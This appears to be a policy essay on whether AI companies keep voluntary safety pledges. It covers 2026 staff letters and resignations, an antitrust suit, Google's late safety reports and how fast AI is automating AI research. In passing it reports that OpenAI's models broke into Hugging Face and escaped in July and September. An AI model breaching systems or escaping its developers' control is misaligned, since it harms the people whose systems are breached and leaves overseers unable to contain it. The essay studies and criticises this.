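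Even a stronger promise might not have legal force. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet laws such as SB 53. In it, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but said that the framework included practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could therefore argue that California can enforce only the newer document, which would leave the promise to halt dependent on informal pressure.

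## Staff warnings, resignations and a joint letter in 2026

Many employees of AI companies warned about their own industry in 2026, but hardly any asked an employer to keep a particular promise. More than 1,100 signed a letter to the US government in July. Several researchers resigned with public warnings, one of which drew over 100 million views. This pressure may have made slowing down more respectable, but there is little sign that it made any company more likely to keep its existing pledges.

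### A letter that executives also signed

On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

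Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day and noted that the signatories wanted a slowdown to be possible later but weren't asking for one yet. Some headlines went further, including ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, signed the letter. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and senior figures at Google and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter.

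The joint letter was very different from a demand that an employer keep its promise. When Google's staff asked Sundar Pichai to cancel the Maven contract in 2018, they could see whether he did it. Amodei signed the joint letter, so he could hardly be its target. The signatories named no pledge, set no deadline and didn't threaten to leave. Signing was also fairly safe for anyone whose bosses had signed, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many people would risk their jobs over a broken promise.

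In terms of the earlier model, the letter did little to increase the penalty for escaping a promise. It could eventually reduce G, the gain from escaping, because a company gains less by racing ahead if its competitors have to slow down too. Commenting on the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If Gao is right, reducing G may well be more useful than making companies feel worse about breaking their word.

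But executives who have signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone can also use that pressure as an excuse to revise their companies' promises. OpenAI had already promised in writing to halt at fully automated AI research, and Anthropic had promised to delay development in two situations. The signatories mentioned neither promise.

The letter might still help staff who object later. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Employees who had worried privately now know that many of their colleagues and managers worry too. If OpenAI reached its research-automation threshold and continued anyway, someone who objected could point to Pachocki's signature. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before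 the government got involved.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the joint letter had more than 1,300 signatories by September. Nolan also wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to concerns like those in the letter. But OpenAI's first restrictions came before the letter, and the company said the August pause was to improve security.

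### Three resignations

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Sharma cited "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and planned to study poetry. About two weeks later, Anthropic removed its pause commitment in a rewrite that had been in progress for about a year. Sharma could have known about the rewrite, but it isn't among the reasons Tech Brew reports.

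In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said that it would label the adverts and that they wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig doubted that this would last, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She was writing about adverts, but the same worry applies to promises about catastrophic risk.

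Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

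In an interview for Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, and he did not accuse it of breaking a promise. He was worried about what it would do later, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

Coxon also gave up all of his equity in Anthropic, because he left after four months and none of it vested until six. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. Some critics say that warnings like Coxon's are hype meant to raise AI companies' valuations. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from that, at least at Anthropic, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He lost his shares under ordinary vesting rules, whereas OpenAI had threatened in 2024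 to take back equity that had already vested from staff who left. Ordinary vesting rules still make it expensive to resign at short notice, especially just before a share sale.

MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Not long before, Anthropic had announced steps to put safety ahead of speed when they conflicted. Two current Anthropic employees did respond, and agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn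 AI could kill all humans*.

The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentioned in a photo caption that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. The company was still getting some bad publicity for the change more than six months after making it.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", improving its safeguards after it found problems. He said this approach guaranteed occasional failures, and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow, careful planning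 prevent a single human mistake from causing a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. OpenAI had already begun much of this work after its models escaped in July and September.

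Constantin notes that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week because the model had failed its safety tests. Robinson's essay can't have prompted that decision, because the newsletter Transformer had discussed it on 29 September, four days before the essay appeared. His departure could have influenced it only if OpenAI's managers knew in advance that he was leaving.

Robinson's complaint was also hard for OpenAI to settle. He called the company's "culture" broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and the Preparedness Framework contains no promise of a good culture. In 2024 OpenAI could delete a clause from its exit agreements and show people the new text, but it has no comparably simple way to show that its staff have become more careful.

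### Why one warning spread so much further

Coxon's post drew over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's drew roughly one million in two days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Yet people more senior than Coxon had been saying much the same thing since 2023.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. Polls had found majority opposition to data centres since February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Another possible explanation is an "availability cascade", in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not the evidence has changed. Support from well-placed colleagues such as Hubinger may also have helped.

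Bad publicity is an unreliable way to enforce promises because its reach varies so much. Sharma and Coxon left the same company seven months apart, and one warning reached around a hundred times as many people as the other. A company deciding whether to break a promise can't predict how much attention it will get. It may reasonably expect most resignations to draw only brief attention, as most have.

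Politicians reacted to Coxon's warning within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, though Lichtenberg doesn't say that Coxon's warning prompted it. These responses could lead to new laws, but none of them was a demand that Anthropic or OpenAI keep an existing pledge.

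### Other departures, and what they cost

Several of OpenAI's senior safety and ethics staff left without any such public warning. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists four from the summer:

- Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams
- Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems
- Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of mission alignment
- Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year

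Axios reports no safety complaint from any of the four, and their job titles alone are not evidence that they resigned in protest. They left during a wider change of leadership before OpenAI's planned share sale, as did the company's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer. One unnamed source described the wider departures as an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders, but Axios doesn't apply that description to any of the four in particular.

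Heidecke left as OpenAI was bringing safety work closer to model development. Chen told staff that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, The Next Web reported. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it broke up the Superalignment team in 2024. It had also dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team in February. Such changes can improve safety if the researchers gain influence over launches, but they can also leave nobody whose main job is to object.

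OpenAI dismissed some of the people who left. In January, it fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, over alleged discrimination, which Beiermeister denies. Beiermeister had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection with Robinson's resignation. Dismissals like these might discourage other staff from speaking up, even if the company had good grounds for them.

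It's hard to say how much any of these departures hurt the companies. The best evidence would be changes after each resignation in the share of safety staff who left each year, the number of candidates who turned down job offers, and the time vacancies stayed open. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish these figures.

Robinson wrote that his three and a half years made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", which may reflect OpenAI's rapid growth as well as turnover. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, some months after Robinson joined. If it had since grown to 5,000 (an invented figure) without losing anyone, at most about 15% of its staff could have been there as long as he had.

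A departure can also help a competitor or an outside watchdog. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he quit. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, which gained a researcher who knew how Anthropic worked.

Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic was still preparing its share sale in November, two months after Coxon's post.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

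On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to quit. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety teams were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company had to win because its rivals were worse, and did not expect governments to regulate in time.

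Bengio wrote partly from experience. He had minimised warnings about his own field for years, and came to believe he had done so because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He also quoted Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at Anthropic, where people accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their part as safely as possible.

Bengio conceded that there were "real reasons to continue", mainly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also had an interest in the outcome, because he was recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to build safer AI. That interest doesn't make him wrong, and LawZero gave people who wanted to leave another place to work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

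In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many safety researchers felt trapped. The usual case for staying was that less conscientious people would replace them, but by continuing they risked taking part in enormous harm. Staying also lets people influence decisions that outsiders never hear about. Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's work on jailbreaks is a modest example, since that work needed staff across the company to cooperate.

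Hubinger and Marks showed that employees can speak publicly without leaving. Their statements probably carried more weight because they still worked at Anthropic and could not be dismissed as disgruntled former employees. Some companies may be less tolerant, and Anthropic might become less tolerant if such statements did it more harm.

The effect of a resignation seems to depend heavily on the person's job. Coxon worked on training models, so his departure slightly reduced Anthropic's ability to make them more capable. When someone who tests safeguards leaves, the company may continue at the same speed but with less caution. Bengio would presumably reply that this work also helps the company release its next model. That is plausible for some safety work, such as making a chatbot refuse harmful requests, but less so for tests that might persuade managers to delay a launch.

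The timing of a resignation also affects how well it enforces a pledge. Once Coxon had left, Anthropic had already lost him, so his resignation could give the company a reason to change course only if managers thought that others would follow him and that the change would keep them. A credible warning beforehand would be more useful. If a hundred OpenAI researchers said they would leave if the company automated AI research without halting as promised, it could avoid losing them by keeping its promise.

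Ryan Greenblatt had suggested in 2023 that staff write down such conditions. Coxon came close when he urged researchers to "call for different conditions", but he did not say what they should be. Benton was more specific. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report more incidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessment. But he addressed these demands to the public, which, unlike Anthropic's staff, can't stop working for the company.

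### Executives agree to slow down, and subscribers sue

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed on the same day. Since this was only four days after Coxon's post, it's tempting to give him the credit, but the executives had started moving in this direction earlier:

| Date | Event |
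| --- | --- |
| Week of 20 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 28 July | Amodei, Pachocki and over 1,100 others sign the letter. Altman says companies may have to pace AI development |
| 6 September | Pachocki favours voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and rival executives agree |
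| 18 September | Subscribers file an antitrust suit |

Coxon may have affected when Amodei published the essay, or made it harder for his rivals to disagree. The breach is at least as good an explanation for the change in mood, since it came before all the other events and gave people a concrete failure to discuss. Drafts of the essay from before 8 September would help settle the matter.

The suit's four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they argue would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

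The plaintiffs object that the companies tried to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

The plaintiffs nevertheless cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination, quoting its reference to "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The letter seems fairly weak evidence, because the signatories were asking the government for help, which the plaintiffs say is acceptable. The executives' public agreement in September fits the accusation better, though saying that everyone should slow down is different from agreeing to do it.

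Benton had warned a week before the suit that companies risked antitrust liability if they jointly agreed to restrain themselves. Amodei had also anticipated the problem, and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between companies "or at least" enabled them.

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, but one that agrees with them to slow down together risks such a suit. A promise that a company makes and keeps by itself should be legally safe under the plaintiffs' own argument, so the suit gives no company a good excuse for breaking one. But the suit does make it riskier for companies to agree on joint limits, which could make such a promise easier to keep.

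## When pressure changed a decision and when it did not

Between 2018 and 2026, pressure on AI companies succeeded most clearly in disputes over a contract, a chief executive's job and the terms on which staff could leave. None of these successes made a company keep an existing safety pledge. When critics accused a company of going back on a pledge, the company usually rewrote the pledge or interpreted it more loosely, and the critics gained little.

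| Promise, or demand where there was no promise | What became of the promise | Who applied pressure | Cost that can be shown | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2018: demand to leave Project Maven | None existed yet | About 4,000 staff | About a dozen resignations | Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons |
| OpenAI, 2023: demand to reinstate Sam Altman | No safety pledge involved | 97% of staff, and investors | None, as staff never had to carry out their threat | Altman returned within days |
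| OpenAI, 2023–24: 20% of compute for controlling superintelligence | Reinterpreted | Safety researchers, press, senators | About 14 of 30 AGI safety researchers left, for various reasons | No public sign that the compute arrived |
| OpenAI, 2024: demand to drop its exit terms | None existed | Former and current staff, press | Bad publicity and public apologies | OpenAI dropped the terms in about a week |
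| Google, 2025: no AI for weapons | Revised | Staff, human rights groups | A few resignations | Not restored |
| Anthropic, 2026: limits on military use | Kept | The Pentagon against the limits; rivals' staff and many customers for them | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, for *keeping* the promise | The limits stayed |
| Anthropic, 2026: pause if safeguards were not ready | Revised | Safety researchers, press | Bad publicity and lost trust | Clearer wording, but not restored |
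| OpenAI, February 2026: extra safeguards for a coding model | Reinterpreted | A watchdog group | None | No public change |
| OpenAI, August 2026: halt at the Critical level | Kept in part | Outside experts, press | None that can be separated from the cost of its security breach | OpenAI paused some training, then released the model |
| Several companies, 2026: demand for a way to slow AI down | Staff named no particular promise | Over 1,100 signatories, and several people who resigned | A few researchers lost | Executives spoke in favour of slowing down, but strengthened no pledge |

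Six of these disputes were over an actual promise. Anthropic fully kept one promise, although the strongest pressure on it was to break it. OpenAI partly kept another. Companies revised two of the remaining promises and reinterpreted the other two. No company admitted to a breach, which fits the earlier model of four choices.

### Promises that made no headlines

Public disputes are a poor guide to how often companies keep their promises. Suppose companies made 100 promises and broke ten, and the press noticed five of the broken ones. A study of public disputes would then contain five broken promises and no kept ones, and would suggest that outsiders catch every lapse.

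Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, largely avoided this problem by starting from the promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made essentially the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. The researchers picked out 30 specific actions from the text. A company got a point for each action that its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed it was taking. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-action pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

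The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 actions), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13%. The weakest area was security for model weights, where the paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The two figures differ because Palantir scores zero in one version and full marks in the other. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%). They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images (92%), partly because companies that make neither got the points by default.

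These scores don't measure how many promises the companies kept. A company got no credit for anything it did privately, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company could also earn a point for one good step while doing the opposite elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. OpenAI scored highest in the year it broke up its Superalignment team, though it got no point for empowering its trust and safety staff.

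All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a US government institute test their models.

Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, against 45% for those in the second, but the researchers suspected that the promises were already closer to the early signatories' ordinary business. They criticised the commitments' vague wording and the lack of monitoring. Among other things, they suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they had done about each part.

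### Google's late safety report

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 led to a much less famous dispute. At the White House in July 2023, Google had promised to publish safety reports for all major new public models more powerful than existing ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part.

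Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to violate Google's promises. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not say whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined the model.

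Google's head of product for Gemini had said the release was "experimental", but according to TIME the company had already given the model to all of its free users. Google published a short model card, its usual form of safety report, 22 days after the release. One AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", Fortune reported. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document that detailed specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

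On 29 August, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model.

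Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its testers included the AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. Journalists had been asking about government testing since April, so the letter seems at least to have prompted an answer.

None of Google's promises set a deadline for publishing, but that is a weak defence for publishing late, since people need a safety report most when they start using the model. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* made a stronger complaint about the promise to explain the role of outsiders. Reporters had asked Google directly whether governments were involved, and it had not told them.

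There is no public sign that the British government penalised Google. When an MP asked in July about the company's compliance, a minister answered that the government expected signatories to "stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the letter, had said in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since delayed its plans for regulation. Later, after another AI incident, a House of Commons committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

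Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. It published the model card on the day of release, 18 November 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The Stack linked that day to a more detailed document, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). According to a parliamentary question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI Security Institute had access to Gemini 3 before its release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) had separate sections on outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation.

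This is much of what the parliamentarians had asked for, but they may not have caused it. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a wider research agreement between Google DeepMind and the institute without mentioning the letter. Google had also given the institute earlier Gemini models to test, so it may partly have been returning to its old practice. The European Union's new code of practice gave it another reason to document its tests.

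OpenAI's safety report for its Deep Research tool was also 22 days late, and xAI, which released Grok 4 in July, had not published one for that model by the time of the letter. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. The pressure a company faces can therefore depend on whether campaigners are nearby.

### What successful pressure had in common

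Pressure seems most likely to work when a company gives up little by complying, outsiders can prove it broke its pledge, the pledge is clearly worded, many staff are affected, and staff, the public and officials want the same thing. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

The explanation that fits the most cases is that companies gave in to pressure when they had little to lose by it. Google gave up a $9 million contract when it left Maven, and OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping its exit terms. Google said it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it mainly had to write up the results. OpenAI's August pause lasted weeks. Keeping the compute promise and Anthropic's pause commitment would have required far greater sacrifices, and neither company kept them as most readers had understood them. The main exception is Anthropic's stand on military use, which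 it maintained while expecting to lose billions of dollars. Having little to lose doesn't guarantee that a company will comply, because Google published its Gemini report late when publishing on time would have taken about the same effort.

Proof is useful against a company that denies a lapse. It helped critics challenge OpenAI's exit terms, and they lacked it in the dispute over compute. But proof doesn't help when a company openly revises its promise, as Anthropic did when it removed its pause commitment and Google did when it dropped its weapons pledge.

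Similarly, clear wording does not always hold a company to its pledge. OpenAI could defend its release of GPT-5.3-Codex because it considered its framework ambiguous. Google's promise not to build weapons was much clearer, and Google rewrote it. Clear wording may affect how a company gets out of a pledge more than whether it does. Anthropic's military limits were also clear, and they survived because the company was willing to accept the consequences of keeping them.

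The number of affected staff mattered a lot at OpenAI, both in the 2023 revolt over Altman and in the dispute over exit terms. Yet only about 5% of Google's staff signed the Maven letter, and they got the company to leave the project. A small minority may be enough when the company gives up little by agreeing. The Altman revolt is the only case in which staff won something that the people in charge badly wanted to keep, and it took almost the whole workforce.

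The evidence is weakest for the idea that agreement between staff, the public and officials explains when pressure works. Safety researchers, journalists and five senators all pressed OpenAI about its compute promise, with no visible effect on how much compute safety researchers received. Anthropic kept its limits on military use even though the Pentagon firmly opposed them. Disagreement can still leave critics without a powerful ally, as it did when Anthropic removed its pause commitment.

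These conditions are hard to separate because they often occur together. OpenAI's exit terms met nearly all of them, so that case can't show which one was decisive. Ten episodes are also too few to test five conditions. Rost (2026) studied six other arrangements for governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and similarly warned that so few cases support "pattern identification, not causal inference". The most useful missing case would be an expensive, clearly worded safety pledge that most of a company's staff cared about as much as their equity.

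### Promises kept without a dispute

A defender of safety pledges could object that disputes show only the failures of a system that usually works without attracting attention. If a company adds a safeguard because it promised to, nobody complains and journalists have little to write about. Similarly, the number of speeding fines is a poor measure of how many drivers slowed down because of the limit.

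Evidence that a promise mattered would have to show that a company did something it would not have done without it. Emails from before a launch might show that managers delayed it because a promised safeguard wasn't ready. Researchers could also score signatories and similar companies that signed nothing on the 30 White House actions, as of early 2023 and again as of late 2024. If the signatories improved more, the promises probably contributed, although companies that choose to sign may differ in other ways. Another clue would be a company that dropped a promise and soon stopped doing what it had promised.

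Anthropic has given the most detailed account of a promise working in this way. In February 2026, it wrote that its RSP "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". To meet its ASL-3 standard for releasing models, Anthropic had developed classifiers, which are automated filters that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 and said they had come "at reasonable costs". Holden Karnofsky has described teams across the company working together to block jailbreaks, which supports Anthropic's account.

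This is fairly good evidence that the promise had some effect. Anthropic named the safeguard and the rule that led to it, and it admitted in the same post that other hopes for the policy had failed. For example, its thresholds had done little to create agreement about how dangerous AI was. But Karnofsky worked for Anthropic too, and both accounts appeared as the company was removing its pause commitment, when it had a reason to stress that the rest of the policy had worked.

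Anthropic also had other reasons to build the filters. A biological attack planned with Claude's help would be a disaster for the company whether or not it had promised anything. Some other companies built similar filters. Anthropic counts their filters as a success for the RSP, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. They could also mean that Anthropic would have built its own filters even without the RSP.

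Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it put the safeguards into effect, so it met the standard partly by building safeguards and partly by reducing what the standard required. Few people outside the AI safety world would have noticed the difference, which means that some companies that appear to have quietly kept a pledge may have revised it instead.

Even if the RSP did lead to the filters, fear of outside criticism may not have been the reason. Managers can use a published target to set priorities even if no outsider would punish the company for missing it.

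The ASL-3 safeguards were also achievable. By contrast, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Silent compliance probably happens and may even be common, but the best example so far is a promise that was fairly easy to keep.

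## Whether the costs would outweigh the stakes once AI automates AI research

AI companies have mostly given in to pressure when they had little to lose by it. Halting research just as AI begins to do most of it could be a bigger sacrifice than any they have made so far. OpenAI has promised to halt if AI fully automates AI research. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own, lower threshold, but its policy no longer requires it to stop. OpenAI's promise is therefore the most likely to be tested in this way, although the best public evidence on how fast AI is taking over research comes from Anthropic.

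In the earlier model, a company keeps a promise only if G, its gain from escaping the promise, is smaller than the lowest cost of doing so. Automated research could raise G and weaken some of the people who impose those costs, but it could also frighten them into imposing larger costs.

### How near full automation is

Most of the METR team that assessed Anthropic concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Those scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about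 the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

METR guessed that AI now accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the necessary boost in steps:

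- Models improve through greater computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply the whole increase, so they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9 times as fast.
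- The easiest ideas run out sooner at the higher pace. After several months of faster progress, the necessary boost might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff put their own boost at about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further on 10 November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that by November below 4%. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

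These forecasts are less independent than they might seem, because Cotra and Lifland's team both reason from METR's assessment, and outsiders can't see most of what METR found persuasive. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, instead started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa tried several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. But this assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

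There is also evidence that the speed-up is narrower than it looks. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easy to train in these fields because computers can check the answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. METR's tests suggest the same. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the length of mostly software-related tasks that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

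A company can therefore work well over twice as fast as before and still need people to decide what is worth trying. Full automation in 2027 seems plausible enough to plan for, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it will happen that soon.

### What a lead of some months is worth

Anthropic's finances give a rough sense of G for a leading company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. If revenue kept growing at that rate, the next two quarters would bring in about $60 billion, compared with about $34 billion if a six-month halt froze revenue at its current level. The $26 billion difference is only 1.3% of the nearly $2 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to sell shares. Even that probably overstates the immediate loss, because a company that halts development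 can still sell its existing models.

The bigger loss would come from falling behind. If investors thought Anthropic had lost its place among the leaders because of a six-month halt, and cut the company's valuation by a tenth (an invented figure), it would lose $200 billion in value.

A halt sets a company back further when research is faster. If rivals are progressing at twice the old pace, a company that stops for six months misses what used to be a year of progress. At five times the old pace, which OpenAI treats as one sign of full automation, it misses what used to be two and a half years of progress.

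How much that matters depends on whether faster progress leads to still faster progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies these feedback loops, judged METR's report to be strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. But such a shortage could still slow progress later, when researchers, human or AI, have more ideas than they can test.

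If progress hits a bottleneck, a company that halts for six months may be able to catch up. Without one, the company that goes ahead might build a lead that nobody can close, and G could approach the value of the whole business. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't check the evidence that matters most for estimating G.

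According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share-sale prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. It would presumably still owe much of that money during a halt, although it could use some of the capacity to serve customers.

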